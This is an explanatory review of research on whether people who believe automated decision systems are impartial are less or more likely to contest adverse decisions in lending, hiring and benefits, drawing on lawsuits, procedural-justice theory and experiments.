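# How perceived machine impartiality changes whether people contest AI decisions

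## What contesting a decision takes, and where impartiality comes in

Banks, employers, schools and government agencies use software to make decisions about people, or to help staff make them. A program may score a loan application, rank job candidates or flag an exam script for cheating. The person affected (the decision subject) can sometimes contest an unfavourable decision by complaining, appealing, asking for a human to review it or going to court. Some of these decisions are wrong, and such objections are one way an organisation finds out.

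Software has no friends, dislikes or career to protect, as a human official can, so many people conclude that it treats everyone alike. Psychologists call this mental shortcut the machine heuristic. Perceived impartiality, the belief that a decision-maker has no favourites, grudges or personal stake, might therefore make decision subjects less inclined to contest. It might also influence overseers, the people and bodies whose job is to find and correct errors. Lawyers, psychologists and computer scientists have mostly worked separately on whether it has these effects and how much it matters compared with cost, information and distrust of machines.

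### One applicant's route to court

Derek Mobley, an IT worker in North Carolina, was unemployed between 2017 and 2019. During that time and the next few years, he sent over a hundred job applications, and all of them were rejected or ignored, according to Weber (2025), in *Millions of Résumés Never Make It Past the Bots*, a Wall Street Journal story. Some of the rejections came in the middle of the night. *AI Workplace Screener Faces Bias Lawsuit*, a note on the case by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, reports that Mobley applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. It is unlikely that a person read that application. Mobley noticed that many of the employers used the same recruiting platform, made by the software firm Workday, and he sued Workday for discrimination. He alleges, among other things, that Workday-branded tests tend to screen out people with depression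 and anxiety, according to *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), a summary by the law firm Cooley.

Most people who receive a rejection email never contest it. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, described three steps that lead to a dispute. Naming is coming to see an experience as an injury. Blaming is holding a person or organisation at fault for it and believing that something could be done. Claiming is taking the grievance to whoever seems responsible and asking for a remedy. If the other side refuses or stalls, there is a dispute. In their example, shipyard workers who had installed insulation for ten years took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing, and their asbestosis became grounds for compensation only once they began to see their condition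 as a problem. The article is among the most cited in the study of law and society, and Hammerslev, in *Naming, blaming, claiming*, still judged its framework highly relevant forty years later.

Software makes the first of these steps harder. Before an applicant can name an injury, he has to know that somebody, or something, made a decision about him. He can't learn that from silence, and he can learn little more from a single rejection. Mobley had a hundred rejections, with timestamps. Blaming is awkward too, because the employer bought the tool and the vendor built it. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes court filings of 10 November 2026 in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about age discrimination. To belong, they must show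 that software "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored them, and years into the lawsuit the two sides are still arguing about whether a machine decided anything about these applicants.

Felstiner and colleagues argued that most potential disputes end early and that naming may be the most important step. The contest rate, the share of adverse decisions that people contest, is therefore hard to interpret. A low rate may mean that there were few errors, or that there were many and nobody noticed. Unnoticed errors are hard to count. Felstiner and colleagues saw this problem with workers who are ill without knowing it. To find them, a researcher has to ask about symptoms, and asking may change what the workers perceive.

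Perceived impartiality matters most directly at the blaming stage. Drawing on the psychology of their day, Felstiner and colleagues wrote that people who blame themselves are less likely to see an experience as an injury or to complain about it. People are more likely to do both when they can blame someone else, especially someone who seems to have caused the trouble on purpose. A program has no such intent. If the pattern carries over, an automated refusal removes the kind of culprit most likely to prompt a complaint, and may leave the applicant with nobody to blame but himself. This is an extrapolation, since Felstiner and colleagues had human opponents in mind.

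### The choice as an inequality

Someone who has got as far as blaming still has to decide whether a claim is worth the trouble. A simple way to write the choice is that a person contests when

E × R × V > C

where E is the perceived chance that the decision is an error, R the perceived chance that a review would correct the error, V the value of having it corrected, and C the cost of contesting in money, time and aggravation.

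Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan that is worth £5,000 to her. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the bank was wrong and a 30% chance that a review would correct an error, so contesting is worth 0.2 × 0.3 × £5,000 = £300 to her. The paperwork would cost her the equivalent of £200, so she contests. If she then learns that a computer made the decision, she might reason that it had nothing against her and halve her estimate of error to 10%. Contesting would then be worth only £150, and she would accept the refusal. With these figures, contesting is worthwhile to her only if she thinks the chance of error is above about 13%.

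The bank could undo that effect without changing her opinion of computers. A short online form that halves her cost to £100 would make contesting worthwhile again, and so would a review process credible enough to raise R to 50%, which makes the claim worth £250. Because the terms multiply, the claim is worth nothing if any of the first three is zero. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2019) reports a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users about platforms' decisions to remove content. Of these, 245 had chosen not to appeal, some for reasons unrelated to whether the platform was right. Some did not know how, which makes C prohibitively high, and some expected no reply, which puts R near zero.

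Nobody literally does this calculation, and it is incomplete. People sometimes contest a decision they know to be correct because they hope to win anyway. Others want to be heard or to get an apology, and would pay more than the loan is worth for it. V is the only term that could include that value. The inequality also doesn't cover the earlier step of naming the injury, and a person who never does so has almost no E. It is still useful for showing where the main views about machine decisions disagree.

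On the first view, apparent impartiality makes people more likely to accept a decision because it lowers E. Fairness heuristic theory offers one explanation, which is that people use their impression of a fair process as a substitute for judging the result. V may also fall, because part of what a wronged person wants is to see a culprit admit the wrong. On the second view, E rises because people distrust machines and suspect that the program missed whatever was particular about them, so they contest more. For those who hold that cost and information matter most, C and R explain nearly all of the choice to contest, and information also determines who faces that choice at all.

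If software really makes fewer errors than the officials it replaced, decision subjects are right to lower E, and the drop in appeals saves everyone trouble. But this justifies their lower E only if they were responding to the software's accuracy. Perceived accuracy, the belief that a decision-maker usually reaches the right answer, differs from perceived impartiality. The woman at the bank went from believing the software was impartial to believing it was accurate, without any evidence about how often it is wrong.

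### Three ways a decision can go wrong

Her mistake is easier to see if we separate the possible faults. One is favouritism, which requires a motive, as when an official rejects an applicant out of dislike or approves an application because it came from a friend.

A decision system can also make more errors about one group than another. Suppose a screening program wrongly rejects 5 in every 100 qualified applicants under forty, and 15 in every 100 over forty. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a program that learns from a firm's past hiring can pick up the pattern from the records. The nearest idea in American law is disparate impact, which covers selection criteria that have the effect of screening out a protected group. Fisher Phillips explains that the judge let Mobley proceed on this theory, which does not require that the company intended to screen him out by race,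 age or disability.

Then there is plain inaccuracy, which can strike anyone. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give it a careful definition. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay. In the fullest sense its decision is correct if it matches that fact: it approves those who would repay and refuses those who would not. The bank cannot see the future, though, so it picks a threshold, say an 80% chance of repayment, and a decision is correct in a second, weaker sense if it matches what the applicant's true circumstances warrant at that threshold. What the bank actually does is approve when

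p̂(x̃) > τ

where τ is the threshold, x̃ is the information on file and p̂ is the model's estimate of the chance of repayment. The file can be wrong and so can the model. Even when both are right, an applicant with a true 75% chance who would in fact have repaid gets a refusal. By the bank's own rule that decision was sound, and it was still a mistake about her.

A machine without motives can have the second and third faults, and it can pass on the first if whoever sets its rules has favourites. So a person may be right that the computer has nothing against them, but they can infer very little about E from that.

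The faults also differ in how visible they are to the person they hurt. Favouritism sometimes shows in a single case, through a remark or a relative's unexplained success. Unequal error rates almost never do, because each applicant sees only one result. Lyons and colleagues likewise note that appeals in general, which review individual decisions, may not reveal biases built into an algorithm, and that an audit may be better suited to finding them.

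Plain inaccuracy falls somewhere between, and much depends on what the decision subject gets to see. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) has the example of a loan applicant whose refusal cites insufficient credit history and a high ratio of debt to income. She has an explanation. She has no means of checking whether it is true of her, or whether it should have sunk the application. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three kinds of evidence ought to reverse a decision by the decision-maker's own standards:

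- wrong information on file, where the correct information would change the result;
- equally well-supported models that disagree about the person;
- some further fact about the person that the system ignored and that would overturn the result.

The usual explanation tools supply none of these. A statement like "with £2,000 more income you would have qualified" can at best reveal an error in the applicant's case or ones close to it. Twelve teachers in Houston faced a harder version of the problem. Their school district used a statistical system to evaluate teachers and, in some cases, to end their contracts. The company behind the system kept its methods secret. As Lyons and colleagues recount, the teachers and their union persuaded a court that this denied them due process, because they had too little information to challenge the decisions meaningfully.

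Freiesleben and colleagues also separate contesting from what computer scientists call recourse. A person seeking recourse accepts the refusal as correct and asks what to change, for instance which debts to pay off first, while a person contesting it says it was wrong. Someone who thinks the machine is very accurate will presumably tend to seek recourse, and may spend a year improving their credit record even if it wasn't the problem.

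### What makes a procedure seem fair

People judge a decision by how fair the process seems, as well as by how likely the decision is to be wrong. Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of that process, as distinct from the outcome. In 1975 the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker proposed that a fair process affects litigants' satisfaction independently of the result, and their data supported this. They distinguished control over the process (the chance to present one's evidence) from control over the final decision. In 1980 Gerald Leventhal listed six criteria, four of which bear on machines: consistency (similar treatment across people and over time), bias suppression (keeping favouritism out), accuracy (the quality of the decisions) and correctability (ways to put bad decisions right). The other two are representation, which overlaps with Thibaut and Walker's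 idea of control, and conformity with general moral standards. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler gave particular weight to voice (the chance to tell one's story) and respectful treatment. A later summary by Tyler and Mentovich, in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, has four headings: voice, neutrality, trust and respect.

Tyler (1988), in *What Is Procedural Justice?*, tested the older criteria on 652 Chicago residents who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Seven factors contributed independently to whether they thought the authorities had acted fairly, including bias, the chance to present one's side, the quality of the decision and the opportunity to correct errors. Consistency, the leading criterion in earlier studies, was not among the seven; someone who has seen only his own case has little to compare it with. That finding may matter for software, because consistency is one of its strongest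 selling points.

On these criteria, an automated decision looks strong on bias suppression but weak on voice, since there is usually nobody to talk to. Its correctability depends on the organisation that uses the program. Oddly, if a route of appeal makes a procedure seem fairer, offering one may make some people more willing to accept the decision they could contest.

### Taking advice and receiving a verdict

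Much of the experimental work on how people respond to machines is about algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion. People show appreciation when they give a judgment more weight because it comes from an algorithm, and aversion when they give it less for that reason.

The term "algorithm appreciation" comes from the title of a paper by Logg, Minson and Moore (2019). In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received a piece of advice (163 pounds, one pound off the truth) and guessed again. All received the same advice, but half were told it came from other people and half that it came from an algorithm. The experiment measured how far each person moved toward the advice, so someone who went from 143 to 153 pounds covered half the distance and scored 0.5. The average was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people. The effect faded when participants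 had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It also faded among professionals who made forecasts regularly, and they were less accurate because they relied less on the advice.

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies of a different choice. In the first, participants played an admissions officer predicting how well business students would do, then bet a bonus on either their own forecasts or a statistical model's. The model's forecasts were more accurate in all five studies. Yet people who had seen the model forecast and make mistakes were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human. Seeing the human forecaster make mistakes put people off the human much less. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants who had seen neither forecaster perform chose the model more often than the human.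 People in these studies avoided the model because they had seen it make mistakes, so the two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which varied a good deal with the setting and with what researchers called the system. Another meta-analysis, which MIT Sloan says covered more than 160 studies and over 80,000 participants, examined when people are averse to AI and when they appreciate it. In MIT's *How we really judge AI*, co-author Jackson Lu says people appreciate AI when they think both that it is more capable than a human at the task and that the task needs no personal treatment. Otherwise, they lean towards aversion. A rejected job applicant could easily feel that his case deserved individual attention.

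But receiving advice is different from receiving a decision. In the advice experiments, a person guessing a weight had her own estimate, wanted only to be accurate, and could freely ignore the algorithm. A person who receives an unfavorable decision wanted a different one and can't change it by ignoring it. We can therefore learn something about E in the inequality from these experiments, but almost nothing about R, V or C.

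A second difference may favour the machine. Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the true result after each forecast, so they could see the model err. But a refused borrower never finds out whether she would have repaid, and a rejected applicant never finds out how he would have done in the job. They are closer to the participants who had seen no forecasts, who were still inclined to trust the model.

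## The view that apparent impartiality makes people accept adverse decisions

When a borrower can't check whether a bank was right to refuse her a loan, people who think apparent impartiality leads people to accept decisions expect her to judge the refusal by who or what made it. They argue that an unwelcome result makes her look harder at the decider. If the decider was a machine, she assumes that it has no emotions and therefore no bias. She then accepts the decision because it seems fair to her.

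The last step has the longest record behind it, nearly all of it from disputes in which a human being decided.

### Fairness as a stand-in for the right answer

That step rests on fairness heuristic theory, which the psychologists Allan Lind and Kees van den Bos developed with several colleagues. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of research on procedural justice, traces the theory to a dilemma. When we live and work with others, we give them some control over what happens to us, and they may abuse it. We seldom know their motives, so we quickly form an impression of whether they are fair and rely on it afterwards.

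People form this impression from information about both the process and the result, and either can substitute for the other. An employee who doesn't know what bonuses her colleagues received can't tell whether hers was fair, so she judges it by how her manager decided it. In laboratory tests, having a say mattered less to people who knew what others had received, or who already knew whether to trust the authority. A rejected job applicant usually knows neither, which should make him rely heavily on his impression of the process. The first step of the argument also has some support from Brockner and Wiesenfeld's 1996 comparison of 45 studies, which found that a fair process typically mattered more when the result was bad.

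Some of the evidence concerns real choices about whether to contest. In *Individual and Corporate Dispute Resolution* (1993), Lind, Kulik and colleagues studied parties to federal lawsuits who could either accept an arbitrator's award or go to trial. Their choice was more closely associated with their view of the procedure than with the size of the award. MacCoun gives the two associations as 0.47 and 0.20, where 0 means no association. Companies, like individuals, relied heavily on their view of the procedure. In 2000, Lind and three other colleagues published a survey of 996 workers who had been fired or laid off. The best predictor of who sued was how workers felt their employer had treated them during the dismissal, which was a better predictor than the amount of money they could expect to win.

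Organisations have noticed that people are more likely to accept adverse decisions when the process appears impartial. MacCoun recalls an insurance executive who wanted advice on making meetings with claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer customers would contest decisions on their claims.

These studies aren't enough to support this view on their own. They are correlational, though follow-up interviews with the dismissed workers suggested that they felt ill-treated before they sued. Those workers also valued honesty and respect, which are hard to attribute to a program. Extending the finding to software requires evidence that people will call a decision fair mainly because the decision-maker seems impartial.

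### What people assume about machines

The idea of the machine heuristic comes from S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Penn State. A heuristic here is a stored rule that, when triggered by a cue, leads to a judgment with little thought. The cue may be as small as the words "automated system" on a screen. *Machine Heuristic* (2019) reports an experiment by Sundar and Jinyoung Kim in which 160 people made airline reservations. They were more willing to give their credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one. But in Penn State's account, Sundar says the type of agent made no difference to people who didn't believe in the heuristic.

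How much the rule influences someone therefore depends on how firmly they hold it. *Machine heuristic* (2024), a later paper with nearly the same title, offers a seven-item scale for measuring this, based on three surveys with 1,129 respondents in all. It also groups the labels people apply to machines into six sets: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. "Fair" and "rigid" can easily describe the same behaviour; for example, a program that ignores an applicant's surname may also ignore that she took a year off to nurse her father.

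Still, when researchers ask about impartiality directly, people tend to rate machines as more impartial than humans. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed*, asked 118 people to imagine applying for jobs at two companies, one where an experienced manager chose whom to hire and one where an AI program did. On a scale from −10 (the human would be more impartial) to +10 (the AI would be), the average answer was 4.18. Choung, Seberger and David (2023), in *When AI is Perceived to Be Fairer than a Human*, also used a job application and found that participants considered an algorithm's decisions fairer and more competent than a person's.

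People may also accept a machine's refusal because they find it harder to picture a better result, and so resent the refusal less. After a manager's refusal, an employee can imagine having asked her on a better day. A program seems to follow a fixed logic that would have given the same answer on any day, so there is less to regret.

### A lost bonus, a car crash and a clicking game

*For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) reports the most direct test of the whole argument, a series of experiments comparing an AI decision-maker with a human one. The table shows the first five.

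| Study | Situation | People analysed | Preregistered | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interns dispute credit for a project and a job offer | 177 | No | Fairness of the decider |
| 2 | Employees dispute credit for a project and a bonus | 421 | No | Fairness; how acceptable the decision is |
| 3A | A driver faces a penalty for a crash while speeding | 248 | No | Fairness; acceptability; commitment to the company |
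| 3B | The same crash | 638 | Yes | The same |
| 4 | A player has to do five extra rounds of practice | 218 | No | Fairness; score in the final round |

The participants were students at an Asian university in Studies 1 and 4, American adults recruited online in Studies 2 and 3A, and mainly Europeans and Africans in Study 3B. Study 3B was the only one for which Choi and Chao filed their sample size and analysis plan before collecting data.

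In Study 1, students imagined being an intern in a dispute with another intern. Either an HR manager with ten years' experience or an AI system trained on ten years of personnel data decided the dispute for or against them. The students then used seven-point scales to rate how fair, impartial and unbiased the decider was. Students who lost rated the AI 0.72 points higher than the manager (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.22). Students who won rated the AI 0.23 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

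The students' preference for the AI therefore depended on the outcome. Losing lowered the manager's rating by 1.84 points but the AI's by only 0.89. Study 2 involved a dispute over a bonus and produced the same pattern. Losers rated the AI 0.53 points higher than the human, while winners' ratings again showed no reliable difference. In both studies, losers rated the human and the AI lower than winners did, but the drop was smaller for the AI, by about half in the first study and a third in the second.

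Choi and Chao's measure of fairness is largely a measure of perceived impartiality, because two of its three rating scales are about bias and impartiality. This makes their results unusually relevant here, but the results can't show whether seeing a decision as impartial leads people to see it as fair, because a single score covers both. Choi and Chao also didn't measure the scrutiny that is supposed to start this process. They inferred it from finding that the decider mattered only to people who had lost.

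The results of the crash scenario complicate this view. The driver could receive no penalty, a three-month suspension or immediate dismissal. After a dismissal, participants thought the AI fairer than the manager, and this was associated with greater acceptance and more commitment to the company. After a suspension, there was no reliable effect of this kind in either 3A or 3B, although most people would consider three months off work bad news. In 3B, the AI's advantage was smaller after a suspension than its average across the three outcomes. Choi and Chao call that last result unexpected and do not interpret it. People may examine the decider only when a decision is dire. Alternatively, a suspension may have looked lenient to participants who had just imagined speeding and causing a crash, so that they hardly saw it as a loss.

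In Study 4, students did a real task instead of imagining an employer. They clicked on dots appearing on a screen, and either an AI or a research assistant supposedly assessed their practice round. All of them then heard that their performance was unsatisfactory and that they had to do five more rounds before the final one. Students in the AI group rated the decision-maker as fairer, and students who gave higher fairness ratings scored higher in the final round, after controlling for their initial score. Choi and Chao also asked how objective and how unemotional the decision-maker seemed. Only how unemotional it seemed explained the link between the type of decision-maker and both perceived fairness and performance, which fits the idea that people trust a machine because it can't be spiteful.

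But the students rated the decider after they finished the final round. A student who has just done well may feel more kindly toward whoever made her practise, so the scores could have influenced the fairness ratings. Treating fast clicking as a sign of willingness to invest in an organisation also requires some prior trust in the theory.

The samples leave out people who paid little attention. In Study 1, Choi and Chao excluded 66 of 243 students, more than a quarter, because they didn't follow the instructions or misremembered the decision or who had made it. Excluding them makes sense for studying how people respond when they know a machine decided. But many people who get an actual rejection letter don't know or notice that a machine decided, and including them would dilute any effect.

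### How much of the acceptance runs through fairness

Choi and Chao's claim about acceptance is narrower than it first appears. They separate two ways in which the decider could affect it. The indirect effect runs through fairness. The direct effect is whatever replacing the manager with a machine does by any other route. Together they make up the whole difference:

total effect = direct effect + indirect effect

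The AI's indirect effect on acceptance is its lead in fairness multiplied by the rise in acceptance associated with each extra point of fairness. In Study 2, losing rather than winning changed the AI's lead in fairness by 0.84 points and its indirect effect on acceptance by 0.61. Each point of fairness was therefore associated with about 0.61 ÷ 0.84 = 0.73 points of acceptance. The AI led by 0.53 points among the losers, so its indirect effect on their acceptance was about 0.53 × 0.73 = 0.39 points on a seven-point scale.

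That is a modest gain, and it is only part of the total effect. The article's running text gives indirect effects on acceptance but no direct or total ones. If an employee thinks the AI is fairer but resents that no human looked at her case, and the resentment lowers her acceptance by 0.39 points, she will find the AI's refusal exactly as acceptable as a manager's, even though the indirect effect is unchanged. Choi and Chao reported an opposing influence of this sort in a conference poster, *Fairness Vs. Sociability* (2021), where people responded worse to an AI than to a human after good news because the AI seemed less sociable.

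The second number also has a familiar weakness, because Choi and Chao assigned the deciders at random but could not assign the fairness ratings. An angry employee may rate the decision low on every scale. MacCoun notes that ratings of fairness and satisfaction may correlate partly because the words overlap in meaning, and "fair" and "acceptable" are at least as close.

### From ratings to appeals

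In a 2026 article for managers, the same two researchers, signing as Chao and Choi, went further and wrote that people are "far less inclined to question or appeal" bad news when AI delivers it. They added that the main risk for employers is resignation rather than rebellion.

The studies don't show that apparent impartiality makes people accept adverse decisions without challenging them. The paper defines acceptance as taking a decision without challenging it, but participants rated the decision from "very unacceptable" to "very acceptable". Someone who finds a decision unacceptable may still not have time to appeal, while someone who finds it tolerable may appeal because the form takes five minutes. The methods sections describe no question about appealing, complaining or asking for a review in any of the studies, including a fifth that tested a reminder about AI bias and again used ratings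 of acceptance and commitment. The scenarios also presented the ruling as final, so participants had no opportunity to appeal.

In the inequality from the previous section, the ratings are evidence about E, the perceived chance of error, although nobody had to estimate it. They are not evidence about the cost of contesting or the chance that a review would succeed. A slightly lower E changes the behaviour only of people who were close to the point where contesting stops being worthwhile. So even a real gain in acceptance might change the contest rate very little or a good deal, depending on how many people are near that point.

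The claim about appeals is a plausible prediction, not an established finding. The arbitration and dismissal studies found that people who thought they had been through a fair process were less likely to go to court, and Choi and Chao found that a machine can make a process seem fairer after a loss. No study has tested both links together, using a machine's decision, a real stake and a working way to appeal.

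The effect may be smaller outside the laboratory. Choi and Chao's participants read about the decider before they learned the result, whereas real applicants often get the result first and learn how the organisation reached it later, if ever. In laboratory work on fairness heuristic theory, having a say mattered less when people heard the result first, and the same could be true of the decider seeming impartial.

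The kind of decision may also matter. The employees Choi and Chao studied stood to lose a job, a bonus or their standing in their firm. Applicants in earlier work were hoping to gain something, and once rejected, they showed no clear preference between a human decider and an algorithm. Choi and Chao suspect that this is why their results differ. If they are right, the effect may be weaker for a first-time borrower or a job applicant like Derek Mobley than for an employee facing dismissal. However, Choung and colleagues' experiment, which used a job application, is evidence against this.

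One recent experiment contradicts this view. In *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?*, Zhang, Fan and Qi (2026) had 250 Chinese seventh-graders imagine losing four points out of ten on a mathematics exercise. The pupils found the mark fairer, and accepted it more readily, when it came from their teacher than when it came from an AI system. Adding an explanation widened the gap. Only four classes took part, each in a different version of the experiment, so differences between the classes could explain some of this result. But the reversal is plausible, because pupils know their mathematics teacher, whereas the HR manager in Choi and Chao's study was a stranger to the participants. Apparent impartiality may increase acceptance most when people have no reason to trust the human who would otherwise decide.

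### Choosing the judge beforehand

Most people who think machines are more impartial than humans still don't want a machine to judge them. Of the participants whose average rating on Claudy and colleagues' slider favored the AI as more impartial, 76.7% chose the human manager when asked who should decide about them. They also thought the human gave them a better chance of getting the job. One explained that a machine "doesn't take into account my charm". Among the minority who chose the AI, 93% gave its lack of bias as a reason.

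That study was exploratory. Claudy and colleagues then preregistered two more to see what would change people's minds. In the first, 369 people chose whether an impartial program or a human known to be prejudiced should decide about a job, a layoff, a university place and a loan. When the human's prejudices favoured them, 63% chose the human, compared with 19% when the prejudices went against them. When they couldn't tell which way the prejudices would go, 63% chose the program. This is good evidence that people want a neutral judge when the alternative is a hostile one. It is weaker evidence of what they believe about AI in general, since the description assured them that the program had no demographic preferences.

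In the last experiment, Claudy and colleagues asked 318 people to imagine being a retail manager applying for a job at a department store. Half imagined that they worked at a prestigious shop and were respected in their profession. The other half imagined that they worked at an insignificant shop and that people in the industry looked down on them. They could choose to be interviewed by the store's current manager or by an AI. In the respected group, 19.3% chose the AI, compared with 41.4% in the group that was looked down on. Low status more than doubled the share who chose the AI, but most people in that group still preferred a human interviewer.

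This reluctance is compatible with the view, because people can judge a procedure differently before and after a decision. MacCoun describes research by Tyler, Huo and Lind in which people asked before a decision preferred the procedure most likely to get them what they wanted, while people asked afterwards judged it by how it had treated them. A job applicant might therefore insist on a human interviewer, hoping to win her over, but later find a rejection easier to accept from a machine. Claudy and colleagues' experiments didn't test this, because no participant received a decision.

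The remark about charm also suggests another reason why people might not contest a machine's decision. Someone who thinks that a program can't be persuaded may expect an appeal to be useless, particularly if the same program will handle it. This lowers R, the perceived chance that a review would correct an error, but doesn't change E, so she would not appeal even though she still believed the decision was wrong. A drop in appeals after an organisation automates its decisions could therefore come from a lower R or a lower E. To find out which, a researcher would have to ask people how likely they think an error is, or promise some of them that a human will hear the appeal and see whether more of them appeal.

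## The view that people distrust machine decisions and challenge them more

People who hold the opposite view expect appeals to rise when an organisation automates its decisions. They think a refused borrower is more likely to suspect that the computer misread her file or missed something unusual about her than to give it much credit for having no grudge against her. They also expect her to resent that nobody can explain the answer. On this view, her estimate of E, the chance that the decision is an error, goes up, so contesting looks more worthwhile.

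This view has one clear advantage because participants in its main experiment said what they would do about a decision, whereas Choi and Chao asked people how acceptable a decision was.

### A rejected applicant and a claimant flagged for fraud

Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, surveyed 5,000 people who roughly matched the US population. Each read two stories. In the first, a job seeker who is very well qualified and a good fit sends in a résumé, completes a video interview and doesn't get the job. In the second, an eligible unemployed worker applies for benefits, and the state agency flags the application as possibly fraudulent and refuses it. Something similar happened in Michigan, where a system called MiDAS wrongly labelled thousands of claims as fraud between 2013 and 2015.

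Respondents were randomly assigned to read that either an AI algorithm or human staff had assessed the application. The rest of the text was nearly identical. Respondents then rated the fairness of the process and said how likely they would be, in the same position, to do nothing, complain or appeal, sue, or join a class action (a single lawsuit on behalf of many people).

People who read about an AI were much more likely to call the process unfair than those who read about human staff. The figures were 65.3% and 23.4% in the hiring story, and 70.0% and 41.5% in the benefits story. The order of the stories inflated the second gap a little, because everyone read about hiring first, and people who had read about an AI there judged the next one more harshly. Among those who had read about human staff in the hiring story, the gap in the benefits story was still about 25 percentage points.

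The published figures on contesting cover only the respondents who found the process unfair. Of these, 87.2% said they would probably complain or appeal over a benefits decision if an AI had made it, compared with 79.8% if officials had. For hiring decisions, the figures were 48.5% and 46.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. In both scenarios, people were also somewhat more willing to join a class action against an AI decision, but no more willing to sue on their own. Treyger and colleagues conclude that respondents were, if anything, slightly more likely to take legal steps against an algorithm.

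### Counting everyone who read the stories

"Slightly" undersells the result. Most of the AI's influence came earlier, when people judged whether anything unfair had happened, and figures that start from people who already felt wronged leave that out. It can be put back by multiplying:

share who object and would appeal = share who find the process unfair × share of those who would appeal

| | Hiring: AI | Hiring: human | Benefits: AI | Benefits: human |
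|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who read this version | 2,440 | 2,560 | 2,633 | 2,367 |
| Found the process unfair | 1,593 (65.3%) | 600 (23.4%) | 1,842 (70.0%) | 983 (41.5%) |
| Of those, would complain or appeal | 48.5% | 46.0% | 87.2% | 79.8% |
| Both, as a share of all readers | 32% | 11% | 61% | 33% |

In the hiring story, about three times as many people both objected to the process and would appeal when an AI decided as when human staff did. In the benefits story, nearly twice as many did. If people who objected to the AI had been only as willing to appeal as those who objected to human staff, the AI figures would still have been 30% for hiring and 56% for benefits. Nearly all of the difference comes from the number of people who felt wronged. In Felstiner and colleagues' terms for the steps towards a dispute, the AI mainly affected naming (recognising a wrong) and had much less effect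 on claiming (seeking a remedy).

The multiplied figures also avoid an unfair comparison. Treyger and colleagues assigned the deciders at random, but respondents chose whether to object. The 23% who objected to the human recruiters may be unusually suspicious or combative, while the 65% who objected to the AI must include many who would have accepted the same rejection from a person. We might expect this larger, milder group to appeal less often, but it didn't. The narrow gap between 48.5% and 46.0% could therefore hide a real increase in willingness to appeal. Comparing everyone who read each version keeps the benefit of random assignment.

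These figures still don't predict the contest rate, partly because people who think a process was fair may appeal anyway. The claimant in the benefits story was plainly entitled to the money, and someone in that position would probably still ask for it even if they thought the officials had followed a reasonable procedure. If half of the people who didn't find the process unfair also appealed, the totals would be 76% for the AI and 62% for the officials, and the gap would shrink from 28 points to 14.

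The answers also report only intentions, and some are hard to believe. Of those who found the AI's hiring process unfair, 24.6% said they would probably sue, but only 9.2% of the whole sample had ever sued anyone. A real appeal takes time and paperwork, and a rejected job applicant often has nowhere to send one. If people exaggerate equally about human and machine decisions, machine decisions could still draw three times as many appeals. But if contesting takes so much effort that hardly anyone does it, the difference could almost disappear.

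Both stories also described decisions that looked wrong or were wrong. Treyger and colleagues chose such decisions because sound ones seldom end up in court. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would also contest a machine's correct decisions more often. If they would, reviewers would have more cases to review but not necessarily a higher proportion of errors among them. As in Choi and Chao's studies, the results describe people who knew who or what had made the decision, because the researchers replaced respondents who failed a question about it.

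### Error, opacity and the percentage

Respondents worried most about errors. In the hiring story, 79.8% of those who read about the AI recruiter agreed that the process might not identify the best candidates, compared with 59.8% for human recruiters. In the benefits story, 72.4% thought the AI's process might lead to too many incorrect decisions, compared with 56.1% for officials. The AI also seemed less transparent, by 9 points in the hiring story and 14 in the benefits story, but suspicion of bias was about the same for AI and human decisions. People can evidently think a machine is impartial and still expect it to get their case wrong.

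Some objections have little to do with how often the machine is wrong. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, interviewed 19 people in a small British city as they thought aloud about fictional computer decisions that denied someone a loan, a promotion, cheap car insurance or a seat on an overbooked flight, or froze their bank accounts. The title comes from a participant who complained that the system took no account of a man's actual ability. Another thought it might be unfair to judge someone by comparing him with other people, because "he isn't the same person". Others found the process impersonal or disliked that there was "no sense of negotiation".

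Better accuracy wouldn't answer these complaints. A man who misses a promotion because people like him have tended to do badly could accept that the prediction is usually right and still want somebody to look at his own record. His E may be low, in the sense that the employer applied its rule correctly, but he wants individual attention, and that adds to V, the value he places on a successful challenge. A bank that answered such a complaint with statistics about its model's performance would again be failing to consider the customer as an individual.

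The interviews can't show that people object to machines more than to humans, because a computer made every decision they covered. A human underwriter who works from the same tables also reduces applicants to percentages. Not everyone objected, either. One participant approved of a loan refusal because the explanation included what would have changed the result, and another thought it fair to turn down someone who already had debts. A third found it hard to say whether a decision was fair, reasoning that a computer just does what people tell it to do.

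People who see no room for negotiation with a machine may also see no point in appealing, even if they think the decision is wrong. RAND's data contain at most a hint that people don't regard machine decisions as especially hopeless to fight. Treyger and colleagues asked people who found the process unfair but would probably do nothing to give their reasons. In the hiring story, 43.9% of those who had read about the AI said the odds of success were low, compared with 60.7% of those who had read about human recruiters. The AI group was also no more likely to say it was hard to know whom to blame. The researchers thought these groups were too small to support conclusions and put the figures in an appendix.

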